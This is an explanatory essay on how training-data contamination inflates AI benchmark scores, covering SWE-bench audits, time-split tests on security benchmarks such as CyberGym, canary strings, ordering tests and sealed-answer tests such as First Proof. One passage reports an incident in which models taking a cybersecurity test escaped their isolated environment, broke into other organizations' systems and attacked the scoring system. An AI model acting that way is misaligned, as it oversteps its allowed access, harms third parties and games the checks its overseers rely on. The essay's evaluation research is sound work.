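OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, the tests for one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. Because the audit covered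 only tasks that o3 had trouble with, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the tasks that OpenAI didn't review may include more.

These faulty tasks are accidental memory probes because they withhold something the model needs to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required an edit_only parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model said the parameter had perhaps been added "around 4.1 or 4.2". It was added in Django 4.1. Here the model drew on its memory while it was solving the task, which an ordinary probe can't show.

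OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 knew the answer and could change its approach over 15 turns, while a judge model rated how much new detail the tested model revealed. A second judge then checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much of the answer in the strongest cases. All three models reproduced a patch or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

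Some of the published examples are more convincing than others. GPT-5.2 received the hint that Django "shouldn't make a database query when username is None" and wrote two lines of code that return early if the username or password is missing. OpenAI calls this the exact patch, but the model put the lines in a different place than the real patch does, and the hint already contained most of the idea. Gemini received only the task's ID and reproduced both of the patch's changes, including the line numbers, which is very hard to explain unless it had memorized the patch.

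OpenAI doesn't report what share of tasks the models remembered, so its audit shows that contamination exists but not how much it inflates scores. The company recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because the same procedure found fewer and milder cases there, and no model produced a complete patch word for word. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken as well.

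### What a failed probe can miss

OpenAI's questioner might have missed some of what the models remembered if it had stopped after one turn, but many benchmark designers rely on a single, simple probe. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) asked three models whether test programs from the OWASP Benchmark were vulnerable, giving them only case numbers such as BenchmarkTest00171. The models were right between 49.8% and 51.6% of the time, no better than chance, so they probably hadn't memorized a list of numbered answers. A model could still recognize a program from its code, however. The researchers also searched 15,636 transcripts for phrases such as "I've seen this before" and found none, though a model can use a remembered answer without mentioning it.

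A model may also refuse to answer. In *Built on Broken Assumptions*, Claude Opus 5 refused a third of the requests to continue code word for word. If testers count refusals as failures, a model that refuses to quote will seem to remember less than it does.

More hints can help a model recall what it has memorized, but they also make it easier to work out the answer without recalling it. *VEX-Bench* (2026) gave models the title of a proposed code change and asked for the rest of its description. One reply matched, but only because the real description repeated the title.

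Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, gave models each SWE-bench Verified bug report in stages, from general to specific, and human experts checked the models' answers for details they hadn't yet received. Every model tested showed signs of memory on more than 65% of tasks. But this includes cases in which the model only named an affected file or function, which is weaker evidence because models in Liang and colleagues' study could name the right file about half the time in projects outside the benchmark. Recall of actual patch code or details of the tests is better evidence, and every model showed it on more than 18% of tasks.

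### Does remembering the fix explain the success?

A model that remembers a fix may also be able to work it out, as in the invented example of flaw B, where some models hardly needed the writeup. Probes measure memory separately from the task, so they can't show whether a model needed that memory to solve it. Some researchers have therefore checked whether models do better on what they remember.

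In He and colleagues' benchmark, a model has to write a program that detects a known type of flaw. After the researchers renamed the functions and variables, the two models recognized only 1% of the CVEs, but their success rates fell by just 3 and 2 percentage points, so memory of the particular CVE seems to have mattered little. However, the tasks include the official patch, so a model had less to gain from remembering the CVE than in a test where it has to find or fix the flaw. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* compared results across projects, and no model with at least ten memorized projects passed tasks from those projects measurably more often than tasks from other projects.

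Wu and colleagues found a larger effect on SWE-bench Verified. When they removed the tasks whose fixes a model had probably seen, the success rates of the ten best entries on its public leaderboard fell by 5% to 12% of their original values. For tasks that would take a programmer one to four hours, the fall was more than 20%, but there were only 42 of these tasks and at most 25 remained. Memory may not explain all of the decline, because the remaining tasks are mostly ones whose fixes developers later rewrote or removed, and that code may have been harder to begin with.

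A model may fail to use a fix that was in its training data. Wu and colleagues found 30 tasks that none of the ten entries solved, even though the training data had probably included the fix. Most often, in 16 of the tasks, the models failed because they looked for the bug in the wrong place.

Low scores are poor evidence that a benchmark is free of contamination. *MPC-Patch-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for software that lets several parties compute a result without revealing their data to each other. The paper argues that recall can't be the main explanation for its scores because the best model solved only 22.9% of the tasks. But a model that had memorized a quarter of the patches and could solve nothing else would score about the same.

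## Do problems published after training settle the matter?

A model can't have memorized a solution that nobody had written when its training ended. Testers can therefore look for recall with a time split. They run the model under the same conditions on problems whose solutions first became public before its knowledge cutoff and on problems whose solutions came out later, then compare the success rates. If the model does clearly better on the older problems, it may have remembered some of the answers.

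Testing a model on problems published after its training needs no access to the training data, and it suits vulnerabilities because most have dated public records. The usual alternative is to divide problems from one period at random. Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*, reviewed 23 studies and concluded that such random splits can't show how a model will perform on future flaws.

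Szolnoki and Antal (2026), in *JavaVulBench*, measured how much a random split between training and test data can inflate scores. They trained four small models to label Java methods as vulnerable or safe and scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the flaws and raises few false alarms. With a random split, the best model, UniXcoder, scored 0.446. When it was trained on flaws from before 2023 and tested on those from July 2023 onward, it scored 0.171. Two of the other models also lost more than half of their score, while the fourth model's score hardly changed.

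### CyberGym's 1,507 vulnerabilities

Szolnoki and Antal chose the training data for that test. Testers of a commercial model can rely only on the developer's stated cutoff. The best-known time split of this kind is in *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects. All come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously runs fuzzers on open-source software. The model gets a short description of a flaw and the code from before the fix, and must write a proof of concept, an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the fixed one.

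The flaws became public between January 2017 and April 2025. Wang and colleagues took 1,368 of them from an existing dataset and added 139 more recent ones, which let them compare flaws published before and after each model's cutoff. The confidence intervals below are calculated from their published counts.

| Model | Solved, before the cutoff | Solved, after the cutoff | p-value | Before minus after, 95% confidence interval |
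|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169/1,419) | 12.5% (11/88) | 0.87 | −7.7 to 6.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133/1,365) | 5.6% (8/142) | 0.13 | 0.0 to 8.2 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108/1,394) | 8.0% (9/113) | 0.86 | −5.4 to 5.0 points |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33/1,365) | 2.8% (4/142) | 0.77 | −3.2 to 2.4 points |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the model were equally good at both groups. Researchers usually call a gap significant if its p-value is below 0.05. None of these gaps is significant, and Wang and colleagues concluded that contamination had a limited effect.

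That conclusion is too strong for GPT-4.1, which solved old flaws at almost twice the rate of new ones. For two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, measured on *n*₁ and *n*₂ problems, the usual 95% confidence interval for the difference is:

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

For GPT-4.1 this gives 4.1 ± 4.1 points, or roughly zero to eight. The formula is crude when a group contains only eight successes. Newcombe's method, which is better suited to small counts, gives about −1 to 7. Both ranges include zero, which is all that "no significant difference" means, so the model may have remembered nothing. But they also include values high enough that recall could account for most of its 9.7%.

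If GPT-4.1's true rates were 9.7% and 5.6%, a test of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in three. Wang and colleagues would have needed about 460 recent flaws, more than three times as many as they had, to detect the difference four times out of five. Adding old flaws would hardly help, because the 142 recent ones account for about 85% of the variance in the estimated difference.

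The other three models did slightly better on the recent flaws, which makes a large effect across all models less likely. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval includes an advantage of 6.5 points on old flaws, more than half its score. o4-mini solved only four recent flaws, partly because it often stopped to ask the user for confirmation.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the recent flaws were harder. Models succeed less often when the known proof of concept is long, and these lengths were distributed similarly before and after the cutoffs. In another test, they gave GPT-4.1 the code without any description. It reproduced 5 of the 142 recent flaws, or 3.5%, the same rate as on the whole benchmark. Memory should help most in that test, because the model otherwise has no way to know which flaw the testers have in mind. The matching rates are probably better evidence against recall than the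 main comparison, although the rate for recent flaws is based on five successes.

The table leaves out Claude Sonnet 4, which had the highest success rate (17.9%) of the models run with little or no extended reasoning. Wang and colleagues included only models for which more than 50 of the benchmark's flaws came after the training cutoff. A fixed benchmark has the fewest post-cutoff problems for the newest models, which are usually the ones people most want to know about.

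### Later security benchmarks

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) makes the task harder. The agent gets the code without a description, and has to find a flaw, trigger it, and write a patch that passes the project's tests.

| Model and budget per task | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, $10 | 19.4% | 18.8% | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no limit | 34.2% | 34.8% | 0.89 |
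| GPT-5.2, $10 | 21.7% | 13.0% | 0.19 |

GPT-5.2's success rate fell by two fifths after the cutoff, about as steeply as GPT-4.1's did on CyberGym, though Shi and colleagues call the results before and after statistically indistinguishable. They don't give the number of flaws in each group, but the percentages and p-values would fit about 6 successes on 46 recent flaws. If so, the 95% interval for the change would run from about a 2-point rise to a 19-point drop, which is too wide to be much use.

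The dates are also less meaningful here because this score counts a patch for any flaw the agent finds. In the main test with a $10 budget, Claude Opus 4.5 found and patched some flaw in 19.2% of tasks. In 7.6% of tasks, its patch also stopped the crash that gave the task its date. So in most of its successes the agent apparently found a different flaw, which may have been older or newer than the cutoff.

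Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, were more cautious. Their benchmark has 45 tasks based on 40 flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels, the core programs of those operating systems. Only three of the flaws were newer than the models' training cutoffs, and these differed in platform and difficulty, so Jang and colleagues didn't calculate a combined success rate for them. Even if a model had solved all three, its true success rate on such flaws could have been anywhere from 29% to 100%.

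Jang and colleagues instead made it harder to reuse a remembered exploit. The memory addresses and values that an exploit has to target change from run to run, so an old exploit with fixed values fails. But as they point out, a model could still remember how the exploit works and fill in the new values.

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) includes one undisclosed flaw among its 12 simulated attack scenarios, most of which use known weaknesses. No model can have read about that flaw, but one case is too few to estimate a success rate.

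Some models do better on recent flaws. Szolnoki and Antal asked commercial and open models to label a sample of 200 Java methods, then rescored the models on only the methods whose CVEs came after each model's cutoff. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.488 to 0.528 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.444 to 0.480. Szolnoki and Antal write that all four of the strongest models improved, and suggest that the older flaws were harder, but their table shows DeepSeek-v3 falling from 0.302 to 0.286.

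These changes are hard to interpret. The full sample includes the recent methods, so comparing it with the recent methods alone understates any difference between old and new. F1 also depends on the share of methods that are vulnerable. If that share is higher among the recent methods, F1 will rise even if the model is no better at telling vulnerable code from safe code.

Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues reported a similar result in *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, presented at a 2026 security workshop. They asked three small models to judge the urgency of 384 vulnerabilities, half from before August 2023 and half from after November 2023. They left out the months in which the models' cutoffs fell. The models had to decide, for instance, whether attackers were already exploiting a flaw and whether they could automate the attack. Average F1 was 0.39 for the older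 flaws and 0.44 for the newer ones, a difference of 0.044 (95% interval −0.005 to 0.093, p = 0.075).

Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that models learn outdated and conflicting reports about older flaws, which then interfere with their judgments. That is possible, since the public record of a flaw often changes as people learn more about it. But the models received a description of every flaw, and for some flaws also advisories or patch code, so they had little need to remember anything. One of the four judgments, the harm to the organization's mission, depended on a profile the researchers made up. The statistical test also treats 144 combinations of model, prompt and judgment as separate observations, although they all use the same 384 flaws. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the reported interval.

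### Code that was never public

Testers can avoid relying on dates by using code that has never been on the public internet. Dozono, Engesser and colleagues did this in *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* (2025). They compared 35 flaws from the private records of Teamscale, a commercial program that checks software quality, with 100 flaws from open-source Java projects. For each flaw, the model received the files that the fix had changed and had to name the methods that needed fixing. The researchers also split the open-source flaws by CVE year. The table gives F1 scores.

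| Model and cutoff | Open source | Closed source | Open source, CVE before 2023 | Open source, CVE from 2023 onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, October 2023 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| o3-mini, October 2023 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, November 2023 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, April 2024 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, October 2024 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

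All five models did worse on the closed-source flaws, with F1 scores about 0.20 lower on average. The drop was statistically significant on at least one measure for four of them. Dozono and colleagues take this as strong evidence that contamination inflates scores on open-source code, but they warn that they tested only one private system.

I would be careful about attributing the whole drop to memory, since Teamscale may simply be harder.

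The closed-source flaws all come from one company's codebase, whose conventions none of the models had seen, and a programmer new to the company might struggle with them too. The result also varied with the type of flaw. Every model's score fell on access-control flaws, by 27 points on average. On injection flaws, in which an attacker slips commands into a program's input, GPT-4o scored slightly higher on the closed-source code, though there were only ten such flaws.

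The time split was inconclusive. Scores fell by about 13 points on average for CVEs from 2023 onward, but the drop was significant only for o3-mini and GPT-4o, and for GPT-4o only in the share of flaws it found. The split also couldn't have measured contamination well. The recent group had just 19 flaws, 18 of them with CVEs from 2023, and the models' training cutoffs run from October 2023 to October 2024. Many of these flaws were therefore probably public before training ended, and for the two Claude models, nearly all were.

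### How dates mislead

Stated cutoffs are approximate, and developers often train a model on newer material after the main training stage. If some of the "new" problems were in the training data, the model can recall those answers too, which shrinks the gap in success rates between old and new problems. Suppose memorization raises a model's success rate by 10 percentage points on problems in its training data. If that data includes all of the old problems and a fifth of the new ones, the measured gap will be only 8 points. Errors of this kind mostly hide contamination, so a small gap is weaker evidence against contamination than it looks.

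The date of the problem can also be wrong. A CVE can appear after the fix, as it did for cilium/ebpf, so testers should use the date of the earliest public trace of the solution, which may be a code change, a bug report or a mailing list message.

A flaw reported after a model's training may still be related to one reported earlier. Wang and colleagues found 18 cases in CyberGym in which the original patch had not fully removed the flaw. A later report of the remaining flaw has a new date, but the first fix, if the model learned about it in training, already shows where to look and what kind of mistake to expect. The vulnerable code itself is also usually older than the report. Dozono and colleagues note that models may have trained on that code before anyone knew it was vulnerable. That could make the project more familiar to a model, though it wouldn't give the model the answer.

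Difficulty can rise or fall over time. Fuzzers and reviewers tend to find the easy flaws in a project first, which would leave harder ones for later. But programmers now write much of their code with AI, and such code may be easier for models to predict. Al Haddad and colleagues cite a study in which some models completed recent code better than old code, and its authors offered this explanation. A time split can't separate these changes in difficulty from the effect of memory.

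Finally, a test set stops being new as later models are trained. CyberGym's newest flaw dates from April 2025, and Claude Fable 5.1's training data runs to June 2026, so none of the benchmark's flaws are new for that model. The results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 can't be assumed to hold for Claude Fable 5.1, because more patches, writeups and discussions of the benchmark could have entered the newer model's training data.

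### Using a second model to correct for difficulty

Testers can separate difficulty from memory by comparing two models with different cutoffs. They run both models on problems dated between the two cutoffs and on problems dated after both. The older model can't have seen the answers in either group, so any change in its success rate comes from the problems themselves. Subtracting that change from the newer model's leaves an estimate of how much the newer model gained from its later training data. Economists call this calculation *difference-in-differences*:

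effect = (newer model, between − newer model, after) − (older model, between − older model, after)

Here is an invented example with 200 problems in each group.

| Invented results | Dated between the cutoffs | Dated after both cutoffs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model | 48% | 34% | 14 points |
| Older model | 30% | 24% | 6 points |

Memory added an estimated 8 points to the newer model's score. This is the 14 points that an ordinary time split would attribute to memory, minus the 6 points that the older model lost on the same problems even though it had nothing to remember.

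This assumes that harder problems lower both models' success rates by the same number of points, which may be false if one model is much better than the other. The older model's rate fell by a fifth. If greater difficulty also cut the newer model's rate by a fifth, that rate would have fallen from 42.5% to 34% without memory. Memory would then explain only the remaining 5.5 points, the difference between 48% and 42.5%. The method therefore works best with two models of similar ability.

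The estimate also includes more than memory of particular answers. A model with a later cutoff was trained on more recent code and discussion from the same projects, which can help it even if the fix was not in its training data. General familiarity with a field helped in a similar way in the retraining experiment by Banaei and colleagues.

The main practical difficulty is sample size, because the estimate combines the errors of four success rates. In the invented example, the 95% margin would be about ±13 points if those errors were independent, so the 8-point effect could easily be due to chance. Comparing the two models problem by problem usually narrows the margin, since both tend to fail on the same hard problems. Quadrupling the number of problems would halve the margin.

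CyberGym has too few flaws for this comparison. It has 142 published after GPT-4.1's cutoff and 88 published after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, which leaves 54 between the two cutoffs. At success rates of around 10%, each model would solve about five of those, and one or two lucky successes would change the result.

### Benchmarks that keep adding new problems

To measure ability rather than contamination, testers can drop the old problems and keep collecting new ones. mufeedvh's benchmark, *N-Day-Bench*, takes new cases every month from GitHub's security advisories, using only projects with at least 10,000 stars (users' bookmarks on GitHub). One model reads the advisory and writes an answer key. The model under test then gets the code from just before the fix, hints about where dangerous data ends up, and 24 commands to trace the flaw. A third model grades the tested model's report.

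Monthly updates limit how long an answer can have been public before the test, but they don't guarantee that the answer was published after the model was trained. A model released this month may have trained on last month's advisories. Each update also changes the test, so a higher score in May than in April could mean the May cases were easier. Testers can avoid this by running every model on the same cases.

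*InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) consists of 322 programming-contest problems in which the model's program has to obtain hidden information by making a limited number of queries. Li, Shen and colleagues update the benchmark only twice a year and publish each update as a separate version. Scores on the same version remain comparable, but a version can be six months old before the next one replaces it, and a new model may have been trained on the solutions by then.

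Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could exploit *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. It updated a benchmark called SCONE-bench with 12 attacks reported after January 1, 2026, the latest training cutoff of any model tested. Each model had to find the flaw in each contract and steal its funds in a simulation. Claude Mythos Preview broke all 12 contracts, taking a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

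Twelve problems are too few to measure a small contamination effect, but they can show that a model is able to succeed without the published attack. With 12 successes out of 12, the 95% interval for the true success rate on similar contracts runs from about 74% to 100%. That rate allows eight attempts per contract, and real attackers had already shown that each contract could be broken. Some contracts may also share code or mistakes with earlier victims, and if so, part of the success would come from knowledge of those earlier attacks. The dollar figure is less informative than the count, because a few valuable contracts can account for much of it. Only one other model, Claude Opus 4.7, broke the truebit contract, and no other model broke makina.

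Waiting for new problems is slow, and there may be few of them in research. Testers can also use sealed research problems, whose authors keep the solutions private until after the test so that no model has read them.

### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can also move the cutoff back by decades, training a model only on text from before a chosen year and testing whether it can work out what people discovered later. This removes the shortage of new problems, since every later discovery counts as one. The talkie models, for example, were trained on English text from before 1931. A tester could ask one of them whether a general procedure can decide if any given program will eventually stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

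The evidence from talkie is much more modest so far. The model that wrote the decoding program may have adapted the example functions it was given, and the task is far easier than proving a new theorem.

Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. A scan of a book from 1920 may include a modern introduction or a librarian's note, and a later edition may carry the date of the first. Date-limited web search has the same problem. A training set contains too many documents to check by hand. Testers can look for leaks by asking the model about later events, but a model that can't name a later president might still have been trained on a later physics paper.

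Modern knowledge can also enter after the main training. Developers usually teach a model to follow instructions by training it on example conversations. If a modern model writes those conversations or grades the answers, it can pass on facts and ways of reasoning that nobody had before the cutoff.

The tester also leaks information. Choosing Turing's question reveals that it is worth asking, and asking the model to prove that no procedure exists gives away the answer. Mathematicians in 1930 had neither of these hints. A fairer test would use the wording of the time and include questions that later proved to be dead ends.

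Old text can also contain much of the solution. Turing's proof uses a version of the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor published in 1891, so the argument could appear in the training data of a model trained on text up to 1930. If the model applied it to programs, the result would be new relative to that data, but part of the credit would belong to Cantor, as it does in Turing's own case. A failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1931 than exists today, and the model may be unable to write a long proof on any subject.

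## Can canary strings and sealed answers keep solutions out of training?

Instead of waiting for problems newer than the model, benchmark designers can try to keep their own problems out of the training data by marking the files so that developers leave them out, or by keeping the answers secret until the test is over. Marking works only if developers cooperate and every copy carries the mark.

### How a canary string works

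The best-known canary string comes from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests published in 2022. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that every task in it includes a canary GUID, a random identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits. Because this string would almost never occur by chance, a developer can search the training data for it and discard every document that contains it. According to the LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings*, many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own canaries, so a filter for the original catches them too.

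Outsiders can test whether a model has learned the string by turning off web search, giving the model the first eight digits and asking for the rest. Each digit has 16 possible values, so a model guessing at random would get the next eight right about once in 4.3 billion attempts. A correct completion is therefore practically conclusive, and the test doesn't need the baseline that most memory probes do.

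A model may also have learned the string too weakly to recite it. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) recommends measuring *canary exposure*, which compares the canary with other random strings in the same format. If the tester ranks *N* such strings by the probability the model gives them, and the canary comes in at rank *r*, then:

exposure = log₂ *N* − log₂ *r*

A canary that ranks first among 1,024 strings has an exposure of 10. A canary the model never saw could have any rank, and a rank of 512 would give an exposure of 1. This test requires the model's output probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

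### What a model's knowledge of the string proves

The LessWrong post lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as models that can reproduce the BIG-bench string. Gemini can do so because Google chooses not to filter on canaries, as Dave Orr confirmed. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google's method is stronger, because it searches for the text of the benchmark questions and so catches copies that lack the string. But Google can only search for questions it has, whereas a canary filter also works on benchmarks that nobody at the company has heard of. The post recommends using both methods.

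Opus 4.5's knowledge of the canary string is harder to explain, since the post says that Anthropic's public statements often strongly imply that the company filters documents containing canaries out of its training data. The model may have learned the string from a page where a line break or missing hyphen caused the filter to miss it.

A model that completes the canary string must have trained on a page that contained it, but that page could have been a blog post about AI evaluation with no test questions in it. Testers therefore have to check the tasks separately. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports such a check on GPT-4-base, a version of the model without the usual chat training. The model perfectly recalled large portions of code from 4 of 19 BIG-bench tasks, which is much better evidence of contamination than the canary. For the other 15 tasks, we know only that the string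 was somewhere in the training data.

A model that doesn't complete the canary string may still have trained on the tasks. It may have seen the string too few times to memorize it, or the developer may have deleted the string and kept the rest of the file. The model may also refuse to recite the string.

### Copies without the string

People who discuss a puzzle rarely copy its canary string. A player who publishes a writeup of a CTF challenge explains the exploit in their own words, and someone else may translate the writeup or summarize it on a forum. A canary filter would remove the original challenge but leave these texts in the training data, even though they are more useful to a model than the challenge.

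Filters that look for matching sequences of words also miss such copies. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test questions raised a model with 13 billion parameters to GPT-4's level. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) calls texts that restate a test item *semantic duplicates*. It also examines whether training on duplicates of some items improves a model's score on other items from the same benchmark. If it does, a leaked writeup of one challenge could help a model with others that haven't leaked.

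Canaries don't help with real vulnerabilities. CVE records, security advisories and patches don't carry them, and the people who write these documents want them read and copied as widely as possible. AI developers also have good reason to train on them, since a model that reviews code should be able to recognize past flaws. Someone who builds a benchmark from real bugs can mark the task descriptions and answer keys, but the official patches will still be on GitHub unmarked. Canaries protect puzzles invented for a test far better than tests built from public bugs.

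### The ordering test

Most test sets have no canary, but the order of their questions can help detect contamination. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) describes a method that uses this order and doesn't require access to the training data or the model's parameters. In many test sets the order is arbitrary, so a model that wasn't trained on the file should assign about the same probability to every order. A model that was trained on it may assign a higher probability to the original order because it learned, for example, that question 18 follows question 17.

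The tester runs the questions through the model in their published order and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to each token. The tester then shuffles the questions and repeats the calculation *r* times. If *b* of the shuffled versions score at least as high as the published one, the p-value is:

*p* = (1 + *b*) / (1 + *r*)

Suppose a file of 1,000 puzzles scores −41,200 in its published order, and 99 shuffled versions score between −41,260 and −41,215. A score closer to zero means the model assigns the text a higher probability. The published order scores higher than all 99 shuffles, so *p* = 1/100. If three shuffles had scored higher than the published order, *p* would be 4/100.

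With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible *p* is 0.01. Stricter tests need more shuffles, and each shuffle requires running the whole file through the model again. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) sets its threshold at 1/(1 + *r*) = 0.0013, which puts *r*, the number of shuffles, at about 770.

Oren and colleagues could detect contamination in models as small as 1.4 billion parameters, in test sets of only 1,000 examples, and in files that appeared a few times in the training data. They then audited four public models and found little evidence of widespread contamination.

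*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and found much more. At a significance level of 0.001, the test flagged every open model except the base version of Google's Gemma. I would check how the files are laid out before accepting all of these results. One of the flagged datasets, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage. If the file keeps those questions together, the published order is easier to predict, even for a model that has never seen it. But this should have affected the Gemma base model too, and the test didn't flag it.

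The instruction-tuned version of Gemma failed the test, which could mean that it was trained on the test data at a later stage. The *Contamination Report* examines both versions of each model to find out when this happens.

The ordering test has other limits:

- It gives false alarms on files with a meaningful order, such as CVEs sorted by date or CTF challenges sorted from easy to hard.
- It needs token probabilities, as canary exposure does.
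- It can't show that a model saw the answers, because a file containing only the questions would teach it the same order.
- It misses problems that the model saw one at a time, and this is how most vulnerabilities would enter the training data, with a patch on one site and a writeup on another. Detecting a single document requires *membership inference*, the kind of test that Banaei and colleagues ran on their retrained model.

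### Private test sets

An unpublished test set needs no canary, but somebody always has access to it. FrontierMath, for example, has several hundred unpublished mathematics problems. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) note in *First Proof* that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems and solutions. This access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders can't rule it out for themselves.

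Running a test on a company's servers also reveals the questions to that company. When Abouzaid and colleagues tried out their questions, they turned off the option to share data for training, but Google still kept the conversations for 3 days and OpenAI kept them for 30.

The answer key also has to be out of the model's reach. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into other organizations' systems. OpenAI initially said the breach had reached an answer key, while independent investigators concluded that the models were attacking the scoring system.

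Even perfect secrecy protects only the test itself. Angulo and colleagues point out that a private benchmark is contaminated from the start if its questions come from public sources, and they name cybersecurity as a field where this is common. For example, a private question about the image program discussed earlier would be new, but the old fix would still be public.

### First Proof

To avoid this problem, a test needs questions whose answers have never been public. First Proof contains ten such questions from the unpublished research of eleven mathematicians, each with a proof of about five pages or less. The mathematicians posted the questions with encrypted answers in February 2026 and released the answers about a week later. The mathematician Terence Tao compared this to the practice in Gauss's time of posting encrypted proofs before revealing them.

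Models were allowed to search the web because the authors' proofs weren't online. The authors had tested about 20 candidate questions on AI systems and dropped any for which a system found an earlier answer that the authors hadn't known about. Even so, related material was public for at least three of the final ten questions. The table also includes a problem from the second round, held in June.

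| Problem | What was already public | What the AI systems produced |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, question 1 | A very short proof sketch on the author's homepage | An answer that cited the sketch as a detailed proof |
| Round 1, question 9 | A 2024 paper with a closely related theorem | An essentially correct answer, with a different proof from the author's |
| Round 1, question 10 | The main idea, in an older paper the author hadn't known about | A correct answer, more efficient than the author's |
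| Round 2, problem 2 | The author's solution to a similar problem | Three correct proofs that followed the published one |

Question 10 shows the main weakness of sealed answers. Tamara Kolda, who wrote it, kept her solution secret, but the AI used a better idea, which she later found with a web search. Sealing an answer rules out recall or lookup of that answer, but the model may know another one. Sealing also can't rule out transfer, which is the most likely explanation for problem 2. Its author, Richard Schwartz, had written before the test that a system would have to find its own proof or translate his earlier one to a different kind of map. Some of the solutions followed his paper line by line and reused its labels, yet two of the three correct ones didn't cite it.

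### Who solved what?

In the organizers' tests before the first round's answers came out, public models solved only questions 9 and 10. OpenAI and Google did better with their own systems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says at least five of its ten proofs were probably correct, after the company withdrew its initial claim about question 2. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports six apparent successes for Google's Aletheia, though experts disagreed about one. Together, the two companies at least partially solved as many as eight of the questions.

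It is less clear how much of this the models did alone, and sealed answers can't show whether a human expert supplied the decisive idea. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, asked the model to expand proofs after experts had commented on them, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts. The company admitted that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation. Google said nobody had intervened in its runs. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the rules forbade mathematical input from humans, but the organizers later wrote that they hadn't enforced any rules on how people used the questions.

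For the second round, the organizers ran every system themselves, with no human help during the run. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the other changes. Problem authors could use AI systems only if the provider agreed to keep no data, and they recorded in advance what was new about their proofs. The organizers dropped two candidate problems because existing papers nearly answered them. About 30 experts then graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them.

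For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems produced a proof that was correct or needed only minor corrections. On problem 5, about random processes, one system found a correct proof that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. That is better evidence of original work than the solutions to problem 2, even though both answers were sealed. The overall result doesn't show how often the systems would solve ordinary research problems, because models had failed on all ten in preliminary tests.

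Between them, the systems solved every problem in the third round, in October. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine and GPT-6 Astra seven, while a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains that referees now scored attribution separately from correctness. They found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. Missing citations make it harder to tell where an idea came from, though a model can also fail to cite a paper because it has never seen it.

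Each set of questions works only once, because the organizers publish the solutions afterward and later models can train on them. The organizers plan another round for January 2027.

### Hash commitments

Security researchers sometimes need to prove that they have found a flaw without revealing it. When Carlini and colleagues described Mythos Preview's findings in April 2026, more than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so they published *hashes* of some of their reports and exploits. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Any change to the file should produce a different string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string.

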